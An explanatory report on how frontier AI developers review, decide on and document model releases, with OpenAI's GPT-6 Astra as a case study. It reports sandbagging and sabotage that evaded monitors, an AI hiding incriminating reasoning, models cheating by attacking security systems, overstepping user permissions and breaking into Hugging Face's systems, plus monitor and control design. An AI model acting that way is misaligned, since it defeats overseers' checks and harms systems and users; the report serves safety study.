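# Safety Review, Risk Determinations and Notification Before General-Purpose AI Models Are Deployed

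## What is decided before a model is released, and by whom?

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the most familiar kind. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models. A developer trains such a model, often over several months, tests it and then deploys it. Deployment can mean letting the developer's own staff use the model, giving chosen partners access, offering it to the public, or publishing it for anyone to run. Between testing and deployment, a chief executive, a committee, a public official or someone else decides that the risks are acceptable. They may record the decision in a signed document, or the model may simply go ahead because nobody objected at a launch meeting.

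The risks range from biased or false answers to mass harm. The worst examples in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) include a model that lets a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon and one that evades human control by deception. The paper explains that the moment before release matters so much because dangerous abilities can appear without the developer expecting or noticing them, misuse is hard to prevent once a model is in wide use, and the abilities can spread quickly beyond the developer's reach. Those who make decisions before release therefore have incomplete knowledge, and any mistakes may be hard to correct afterwards.

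### The vocabulary of risk

The terms come from ordinary safety work and apply, for example, to a childminder looking after four toddlers in a house with a garden pond. The pond is the hazard, the thing that can do harm. Severity is how bad the harm would be, which here is very bad because a toddler can drown in shallow water. Likelihood is the chance of the harm happening over a given period, such as a summer. Risk combines severity and likelihood. If the childminder puts up a fence with a self-closing gate, a fall into the water is just as dangerous but much less likely. The risk that remains, because a visitor might prop the gate open or an older child might climb over, is the residual risk. When she decides that this risk is acceptable and lets the children outside, she has accepted it. Formal risk acceptance is the same decision made by someone who has the authority to make it and takes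 responsibility for the consequences.

With AI, the person who accepts the risk is different from the people who bear it. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the UK government's guide to company safety policies, notes that thresholds for acceptable risk often concern costs and benefits that fall on the rest of society, so companies might publish the thresholds and consult outsiders when setting them.

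Likelihood is also much harder to estimate for a new model than for a pond. Nobody has decades of accident records to show how likely the model is to help someone build a weapon, and the officials doubted that any fixed set of tests could yet detect all the known risks reliably. They offered "as low as reasonably practicable", a phrase from older industries, as one possible standard for accepting risk. Taken alone, that standard covers only the developer's effort, and a large risk could remain after the developer had done everything practicable.

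Anderljung and colleagues would count an ability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk of harm compared with what people could do without it.

### Review, determination, documentation and notification

In everyday talk about AI, "safety review" can mean any of four things, and it helps to keep them apart.

- Review is the testing and analysis: experiments that measure what the model can do, red teaming (in which people attack the model to make it misbehave), and an estimate of what could go wrong. It produces findings.
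- Determination is the decision. A safety determination is a recorded decision, by a named person or body, that a model's residual risk is acceptable for a stated use.
- Documentation is what the developer writes down and who may read it. It runs from internal memos to the system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards.
- Notification is telling an authority about the model before or at deployment.

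The childminder does all four if she tests the gate, makes a decision, records it in her daybook and tells the council. She could also do any one of them alone, and so can an AI developer. A company can test a model for months and publish every score without saying who judged the remaining risk acceptable, or by what standard. It can also notify a government of a model it has barely tested, or make a careful decision and tell nobody.

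The British guide makes suggestions under each heading but stresses that none is mandatory. For the determination, it lists board approval of the company's policy and named individuals who answer for key decisions. For documentation, it suggests a complete version for government and a public version without the details that would expose a model's weaknesses or teach dangerous techniques. For notification, it suggests telling the authorities when a model reaches a risk threshold and again before deployment, when the safeguards are in place and the company has assessed the residual risk.

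### Forms of deployment

The kind of use the decision covers matters a great deal. A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training produces, and anyone who holds them can run the model. Whether a developer can take a model back therefore depends largely on where the weights are.

| Form of deployment | Who can use the model | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff and systems | Yes, by switching the model off |
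| Limited release | Selected partners, customers or testers | Yes, as long as the weights stay on machines that the developer controls |
| Public release through an app or an API (an interface for other companies' software) | Anyone who signs up | Yes, though customers may depend on the model by then |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | No |

Reversing a deployment stops further use, but it does not undo harm already done or recover stolen copies of the model. For that reason, the British officials noted that merely possessing some models may be dangerous, and that a company might need stronger security before using such a model even internally. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that developers often use models in-house and try them out with paid testers before any wide release, which blurs the line between development and deployment and means that a model can cause harm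 before it is released.

Open weights are a hard case because users can remove the safeguards and add abilities that the developer never tested, and the developer cannot recall the files if problems are found later. The British guide also says open models significantly benefit researchers, including safety researchers, and that these benefits may in some cases outweigh the risks. It generally advises making small or reversible deployments before large or irreversible ones. It treats giving an existing model extra capabilities, such as tools or internet access, as a further stage with its own risks.

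### Three ways to allocate the decision

Who gets to decide is a separate matter from how well they do it. Three arrangements recur throughout the regulation of risky products.

**The developer decides.** Under self-determination, the developer judges its own model and releases it when satisfied. A regulator, claimant or prosecutor who wants to stop or punish the release must prove that the developer broke a duty or caused harm. If nobody acts, the model goes into use. The law can still be strict. A legislature can order developers to test, keep records and take reasonable care, and Anderljung and colleagues describe a supervisory authority that could fine offenders, name them publicly or bar them from the market. These penalties come after the developer's decision to release. A duty to notify the authority changes little if it carries no waiting period, because the authority has no scheduled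 chance to prevent the release.

**The developer notifies the authority and waits.** The developer files specified information and delays release for a fixed period, perhaps 30 or 90 days, during which the authority may object or ask for more information. The developer has to produce an adequate file, but the authority has to find a reason to object before the period ends. If it doesn't act, the release goes ahead, so the protection depends on the authority's ability to review the file in time.

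**An authority must approve.** Under pre-market approval, nobody may sell or use a product until an authority approves it, and the maker must show that it meets the standard. Anderljung and colleagues compared a licence to deploy a frontier model with the rules for medicines, which companies may sell only after proper testing, and noted that aviation, power generation and banking also require licences. They also considered a licence to develop a model, because someone could steal a model before it is deployed.

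The arrangements differ most when the authority is slow, short of staff or mistaken. If the developer decides, or if release is allowed once a waiting period ends, the public is exposed to any danger an official missed. If release requires approval, an official who does nothing holds up the product, which harms the developer and everyone who would have benefited from it. Anderljung and colleagues thought that self-regulation alone would probably not be enough for frontier models, but they also warned that premature rules could lock in poor standards, that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and that an industry can more easily capture regulators who lack expertise.

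### From model cards to SB 1047

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a record of one or two pages with each trained model. Mitchell and colleagues had in mind failures such as commercial face recognition that made far more errors on darker-skinned women, which were discovered only after the systems were in use. A model card would state the model's intended and out-of-scope uses and break down its measured performance by group, such as age, sex and skin type. The paper includes sample cards for a system that detects smiles in photographs and another that detects toxic comments. None of the card's nine headings is for the decision to release the model or the name of the person who made it. The cards were meant to help buyers, users and policymakers judge a model for themselves.

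By 2023 the models were far more general, and a statement of intended use covered much less of what people could do with them. Anderljung and colleagues, 24 authors from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, proposed to tie the release to the findings. A developer would assess the risk before deployment, outside experts would scrutinise the model, and the result would settle what happened next:

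- If a severe risk was extremely unlikely, the model would need no extra restrictions.
- If the assessment was inconclusive, the developer would watch the model closely for a period such as 12 months and keep the weights from high-risk parties.
- If the model had some severely dangerous uses and some safe ones, it could go out with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on users.
- If the developer could not confidently reduce a severe risk, it would keep the model back and consider deleting it.

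They thought licensing could be an excessive burden for the models of 2023, and that it was justified only where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate.

Governments began by asking developers to take voluntary measures, which left the decision to release a model with the developers. In July 2023 leading developers made voluntary commitments to the White House, and in October, days before an international summit on AI safety, the British government published its guide. It sets out nine processes, and many leading companies had already committed to six of them in July, including testing, information sharing and the protection of model weights. The six did not include "responsible capability scaling", the process that deals with the release decision itself. Under this process, a company sets risk thresholds in advance, attaches safeguards to each,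 reassesses the remaining risk and prepares to pause if the safeguards are missing. Companies had just begun to write such policies, now usually called safety frameworks. The first appeared in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by a research organisation that tests frontier models.

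California came close to writing the decision into law. The March 2024 version of SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, contained a "positive safety determination". As the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explains, a developer made this determination if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that a model had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety and for later modifications. One such capability was enabling a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. The developer had to consider before training began whether it could make the determination. If it did make one, it had to certify it under penalty of perjury and send it to a new state office with the reasons. A developer that could not make the determination took on further duties, including a written safety protocol, the means to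 shut the model down, and tests after training. If those tests supported a positive determination, the developer could submit its certificate up to 30 days after release.

The design gave developers an awkward incentive to find their own models safe, since doing so exempted them from much of the law. A later draft called the same provision a "limited duty exemption", and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed amendments to eliminate it.

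The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed in August, applied at first to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million. Before release, a developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care over safeguards. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The same duties applied before any use other than training, evaluation or legal compliance, so they covered internal deployment. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) had found no mention of private use in the July draft and could not tell how the bill would affect companies that used models in-house.

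A senior officer then had to sign a statement of compliance, with the outcome of the assessment, and send it to the state's Attorney General within 30 days after first use or release. The state could sue, but it had no waiting period in which to object, so SB 1047 left the release decision to the developer. Supporters presented the bill's modest demands as a strength. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* argued that many leading developers already did similar testing and that the White House commitments called for similar actions.

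Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to its scope. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill held large models to stringent standards even for basic functions, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he did not object to requiring developers to assess their models before release.

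## How do AI developers make and record the decision today?

Developers of frontier models decide whether to release them under safety frameworks that the developers write, interpret and revise themselves. The steps are similar across companies. A developer identifies how a model could cause a disaster, sets the capability level at which that becomes a serious concern, tests for it, adds safeguards and presents the results to an internal group. Someone senior signs off, and the company publishes part of the record in a system card. OpenAI's process is the easiest to follow because in August and September 2026 the company published an account of one decision as it made it.

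### The steps at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff begin with threat models, which are accounts of how a model's abilities could lead to severe harm. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks an ability closely if it could plausibly lead to harm on that scale, if the company can measure the ability, if people could not already do the same harm with older tools (those of 2021, for example), and if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three kinds of ability met these criteria in April 2025, and OpenAI set two capability thresholds for each, High and Critical.

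| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole making of a biological threat without human help when connected to the right equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
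| AI self-improvement | Helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

A model that reaches High capability needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it and suitable security while OpenAI develops it. A model that reaches Critical capability also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plan to release it. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet determined what safeguards would be adequate for a Critical model, so its framework required it to halt further development of any model that reached Critical in any of the three abilities until it had done so.

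OpenAI tests its models with automated evaluations, which it can repeat for every new version, and with slower studies led by experts. If a model deliberately does badly in a test, which researchers call sandbagging, the testers have to find a way round it or assume a cautious upper limit for what the model can do. The findings go into a Capabilities Report.

A Safeguards Report covers the protections and how well they work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its members commonly filter dangerous material out of training data. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse harmful requests, uses classifiers to automatically screen inputs and outputs, and looks for abusive accounts afterwards.

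Both reports then go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of safety leaders from across OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group assesses the residual risk and can recommend deployment, more testing or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and OpenAI has promised the full board periodic safety briefings.

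They all ask whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the 2025 version clearly better than the old one, but objected that the sections on safeguards gave no level of assurance, so the framework was not much of a commitment. The objection is fair, because two honest reviewers could read the same Safeguards Report and disagree about whether the risk was small enough, and the standard gives them no way to settle it.

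It is also somewhat unclear who does the work beneath the advisory group. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

The last step is publication. OpenAI releases its findings with each frontier model, usually in the system card, and often includes summaries of tests by outside organisations. It also supports those organisations in publishing fuller accounts, after reviewing them for confidentiality and accuracy. In May 2026 the company added a *Frontier Governance Framework*, with sections on model reporting and on who is responsible for managing risk. The framework is meant to show how OpenAI's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework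 as still the foundation.

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed an approach that went beyond its current Preparedness Framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* noted that much of the document dates to 2023, when the thresholds were still a distant prospect. On September 28, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices, including structured safety documents before training continues. No new version of the Preparedness Framework seems to have appeared by late November, so the April 2025 version is the one to use when judging that summer's decisions.

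### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the problem of rivals

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company originally pledged to pause if a model became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3, in force since February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Version 3 relies on published Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the risks of its models and the protections around them.

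OpenAI also has a competitor clause, which lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks in the world had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Its safeguards would also have to stay stricter than the rival's.

The argument for such clauses is reasonable. If a careful company stops and a careless one doesn't, the public still faces the danger, and the careful company loses its influence over what happens next. But the clause changes what the decision means. A model that could help to kill thousands of people is no safer because another company is three months behind. The developer is now claiming that its release adds little to an existing danger, rather than that the danger is acceptable. Every company in a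 close race can make that claim at the same time. Readers of the published decision need to know which claim the developer is making.

Google DeepMind's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, are the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added protections. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, they covered weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, and the company also set out an approach to models that might undermine human control. Google DeepMind tests models for early signs that they are nearing a level. When a model reaches one, employees write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Employees also review the case before external launch. The 2025 version extended this review to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities.

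### When a developer "cannot rule out" a threshold

Test results near a threshold are often unclear. A model may solve most of the problems but fail the hardest, or experts may disagree about what its scores mean outside the laboratory. The developer can wait for firm evidence that the model has crossed the threshold, or it can make a precautionary determination, which means treating the model as if it has crossed the threshold until the evidence shows otherwise.

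Suppose a developer thinks there is a one-in-three chance that a new model has reached a dangerous level. If its rule requires stronger safeguards only once the model has been shown to be dangerous, the developer releases it with ordinary ones. If the rule requires them unless the model has been shown not to be dangerous, the same model with the same scores gets the stronger safeguards. The second rule moves the burden of proof from those who fear the model to those who want to release it, as did the "positive safety determination" in the early draft of SB 1047.

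In May 2025, Anthropic decided to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections against biological and chemical weapons, although it had not established that the model needed them. OpenAI made the same kind of decision about biology two months later with ChatGPT agent, and in February 2026 it released the first model that it "treated as" High in cybersecurity.

The practice has little downside at that level, because the developer already has the safeguards and a false alarm at worst wastes some effort and annoys some users. The developer also avoids having to prove something it may not know how to measure. A false alarm is far more disruptive at the Critical level, where OpenAI's rule was to halt development.

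The precaution also settles only half of the decision, by fixing what the developer assumes about the model's abilities. Someone must still decide whether the safeguards are good enough for a model with those abilities, without an equivalent presumption that they are inadequate until proved otherwise.

### GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model it was testing. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and the views of experts. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High or lower.

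OpenAI then isolated its test environments more strictly, strengthened the protection of the model's weights and monitored the model's actions more closely. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements, and said it would ask government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model. OpenAI reported that by August 18 a significant number of Astra tasks were still on hold, but some training and evaluation had met the requirements and continued.

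On September 1 the company went further. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level. The grounds were fairly concrete:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and along the way it found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.
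- In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-defended web browser and ran commands on the computer underneath.
- It also combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control.

In the same post, OpenAI announced that it could release Astra because the model's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It meant the risk from criminals using Astra and from Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for.

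On criminal misuse, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in a set of tests that used tricks to get round its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To test for unauthorised actions, it gave models very hard hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. As a second layer of protection, classifiers would check the model's reasoning and actions and stop anything that looked unauthorised.

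These are large improvements, but they compare Astra with an older and less capable model. At a refusal rate of 91.5%, Astra does not refuse about one forbidden request in twelve, which leaves the other safeguards to stop it. The post does not give a minimum refusal rate for releasing the model. OpenAI was also still running a new round of red teaming when it announced its conclusion.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), reported that a limited set of organisations got the model first, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers to follow "in the coming days". Only a small group of testers could use its strongest cyber abilities. OpenAI accepted that this restriction would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own security weaknesses, according to Axios'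 *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The decision therefore covered two versions, an ordinary one for the public and a more capable one for people OpenAI had chosen.

The company published a full system card that day and a summary, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The summary includes a finding that counted against the model, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing it. Astra had more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and was less likely to put incriminating things in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform in evaluations without detection and sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI answered that this happened mostly under instruction, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules. That is a sensible reason to think the overall risk had fallen, but it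 relies more on the model's good behaviour at a time when that behaviour was becoming harder to check.

OpenAI published its grounds, its conclusion and the conditions of use, but was less clear about who decided to accept the risk. In its posts of August 7, September 1 and September 3, it wrote only of what "we" concluded. None of the posts names an executive, reports what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or mentions the board committee. Under the framework, the decision belonged to OpenAI's leadership.

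Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI followed the instruction to halt development. On a strict reading, "cannot rule out" means treating the threshold as crossed, so all development of Astra should have stopped on August 7 until OpenAI had specified safeguards for a Critical model, but some continued. On a looser reading, the instruction applied only from September 1, when OpenAI confirmed the level. By then the company had set out its requirements, but these were aims, such as that safeguards must "robustly prevent" attackers from using the model and quickly contain unauthorised actions. The strict reading seems closer to the purpose of a precautionary determination, because the burden of proof shifts only partly if a developer makes the determination but does not do what its own policy then requires.

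### GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks after the launch, OpenAI was shelving the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, Reuters reported on September 28, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. In internal tests, the model had sometimes done things its users had not permitted. Smith (2026), in *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch*, wrote that the company had "scrapped" the model, which sounds more final than shelving it.

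On September 1, OpenAI had singled out this same property for praise in GPT-6 Astra, which it said kept within its authorised scope. A newer version of a model can therefore do worse on the property that justified releasing the old one, so a determination for one version is little evidence about the next. The case also shows that a company can decide against a launch it has already planned. The reports attribute the decision to OpenAI as a whole, and the public learned the reason from a newspaper. For GPT-6 Astra, outsiders could at least compare the decision with pages of test results.

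### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. Anthropic reported in the system card that the model had reached CB-1, the company's threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns new ones. The company rated the risk from misalignment, the danger that the model would act against its developer's or users' intentions, as "low".

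CB-1 and CB-2 describe what the model can do and determine which protections it needs. Reaching CB-1 is therefore no reason to withhold the model if the protections for that level are in place. The finding that the model has not reached CB-2 matters more, because it let Anthropic release the model without having to meet the higher level's requirements. If that finding is wrong, the safeguards are too weak for what the model can do.

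"Low" is an estimate of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Someone still has to decide whether that risk is acceptable. If millions of people use a model, even a low chance of a very bad result could be a lot of risk.

Anthropic made all three judgements about its own model. The 2024 version of its policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy, so outsiders knew which two people to ask about it. The two then informed the board.

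### OpenAI's three stages

The decisions on Astra were about release to customers. OpenAI had learned in July 2026 that models can also be dangerous before release, when models being tested broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. On November 18, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, 2026).

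| Stage | Where the model works | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated systems, cut off from the internet | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | In staff's everyday work, with access to the internet, Slack messages, source code and internal systems | The model's own good behaviour, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | With customers and the public | The model's own good behaviour, classifiers and investigation after the event |

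OpenAI treats the move from research to internal use as a big change in risk, because the model can then affect the systems the company runs on. Before the move, staff test whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and whether monitors can follow its actions. One method is to replay records of earlier work by Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, and see how the new model behaves. For Astra, OpenAI described this step as a "blocking" evaluation, which the model had to pass before staff could use it.

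Before external release, staff run more safety tests, review any warnings that the monitors raised during internal use and publish the system card. Outsiders also test the most capable models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that in the same month OpenAI agreed to give four independent evaluators, including METR, deeper access to its unreleased models and internal systems. The evaluators are to assess these and publish their findings.

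The three stages fill a gap by putting a review before internal use as well as public launch. Internal use also produces better evidence than a laboratory test because people give the model real work. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says OpenAI expects its demands for stronger evidence to slow its releases.

However, the sign-off is looser than the diagram suggests. According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group *may* check the decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them. If the group doesn't have to check every decision, some reviews could be done entirely by people who want the model to advance.

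### Developers of open-weight models

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 most closely resembled OpenAI's approach, and OpenAI credits it with helping to shape its own criteria. Meta would not release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold, and would stop developing one that reached "critical", unless it could reduce the risk. The French developer Mistral made the Seoul promise to publish a framework, but the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its R1 model describes the training method and benchmark scores at length, but it sets no capability threshold and does not explain why the company judged it safe to publish the weights. A version published in *Nature* that September, eight months after the model became available to download, added a safety evaluation.

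A developer that adopted OpenAI's framework would have trouble using it for open-weight models. For Astra, OpenAI relied on stricter treatment of suspicious accounts, limited access to the strongest abilities, and monitors that could stop a task partway through. These safeguards work only when the model runs on machines the developer controls. The developer of an open-weight model would have to show that it was acceptably safe even with its safeguards removed, which is much harder to sign off on.

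## How strong is the evidence behind the published documents?

Outsiders checking a release decision must rely mostly on the developer's safety framework and system card. Researchers who graded developers on these documents gave them low marks. Even a complete and honest system card can be no better than the tests behind it, and some of those tests prove much less than their scores suggest.

### Grades for frameworks and companies

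In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They did the work at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. They published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so readers can dispute individual scores.

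Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could do much better by adopting practices already in use. The gap was widest in governance. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

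Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it will accept. This is the most damaging result for anyone trying to check a safety determination, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company kept to its own limit if it never stated one.

Stelling and colleagues' percentages measure only whether a commitment was on paper, not whether it was good or whether the company kept it. They also took their ideal from an earlier proposal by co-author Siméon Campos and others, so a low score partly reflects disagreement with SaferAI about how to manage risk. The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic replaced its top-scoring policy about two months later with the version that dropped the pledge to pause.

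The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, has a broader scope. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to June 3, 2026.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- |
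| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The risk assessment grades come closest to grading system cards, because they cover the tests that companies ran on their leading models and whether outsiders checked those tests. The index also found weak links between testing and deployment decisions. It found no procedure at xAI that tied a crossed threshold to a deployment decision, and it could not establish which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without the agreement of its executives.

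These grades only partly confirm SaferAI's, because the institute's own panel did the marking but used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for the framework grades. The overall grades also cover matters that have little to do with a release decision, such as military contracts and whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, so the two narrower columns are more useful here.

A bigger weakness is that the Future of Life Institute could not verify what the companies reported and had to assume it was true. Four of the nine companies did not answer its survey. A company that tests carelessly could therefore score higher than a careful one by publishing a better account of its tests.

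### Late and missing documents

Some documents are published after the decisions they are supposed to explain. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August. DeepSeek's safety evaluation of R1 came eight months after the model's release.

Some documents are never published. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. That description may have been accurate, but it meant that OpenAI itself decided which of its models needed a document. Mistral promised in May 2024 to publish a safety framework, and two years later the Future of Life Institute was still urging it to publish a full one.

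Published cards can also leave out important safety information. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) noted that developers have adopted model cards and system cards unevenly, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Developers are unlikely to test for misuses they have not thought of.

### What a clean test can prove

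If a developer sends its model 3,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses every one, the result sets an upper limit on how often the model fails but doesn't show that it is safe.

Let *p* be the chance that the model fails on any one request. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The developer wants to know how large *p* could be without making a clean run very surprising. The usual convention is to find the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

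(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and *p* is about 3/*n*.

By the statistical rule of three, a developer that runs 3,000 trials without a failure can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot show that. If users make a million dangerous requests, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 1,000 failures. To lower the limit to 1 in a million, the developer would need three million trials without a failure.

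A pass mark means little until the developer says how many risky requests it expects and how bad each failure could be. A thousand usable answers about making a pathogen would be much worse than the embarrassment of a thousand rude replies, even though most people who got such an answer would still lack the skill or equipment to act on it.

The same arithmetic applies to GPT-6 Astra, which never tried to reach the forbidden targets in OpenAI's tests of unauthorised actions. The true rate of attempts could still be as high as 3% after 100 tests without an attempt, or 0.1% after 3,000, so a zero in a system card is hard to interpret without the number of tests.

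Even these limits are optimistic, because the rule assumes the trials are independent. If the 3,000 requests are 30 scenarios, each reworded 100 times, the model may treat all the versions of a scenario alike. The useful sample is then closer to 30, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 10%.

The rule also assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, but people who want a forbidden answer look for failures. If a model fails on one independent attempt in 1,000, someone who makes 3,000 attempts, which software can automate, has a 95% chance of at least one success. Once a wording works, the attacker can reuse and share it, and the average failure rate in the system card no longer applies to anyone who uses it.

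Developers can make their tests of ordinary use much more realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. They used the number of bad replies to forecast the model's behaviour, then checked the forecast against what happened after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

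Across several of these releases, the method correctly predicted whether a type of forbidden content would become more or less common in 12 of 13 comparisons where the rate changed substantially. Predictions based on a standard set of difficult prompts were correct in 7 of the 13. But for GPT-5.4, the latest of the four models, the method's forecasts of actual rates were overall no better than assuming that it would misbehave as often as the model before it. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of cheating that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

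Williams and colleagues excluded traffic from business customers, other companies' software and Codex, so they measured misbehaviour in consumer chat but not in much of the work where a model can act on other systems. They did not expect to detect new misbehaviour rarer than about 0.003%, or 30 cases per million replies. Their results are good evidence about common faults but little evidence about a rare catastrophe, for which they still want traditional stress tests.

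### Models that recognise a test

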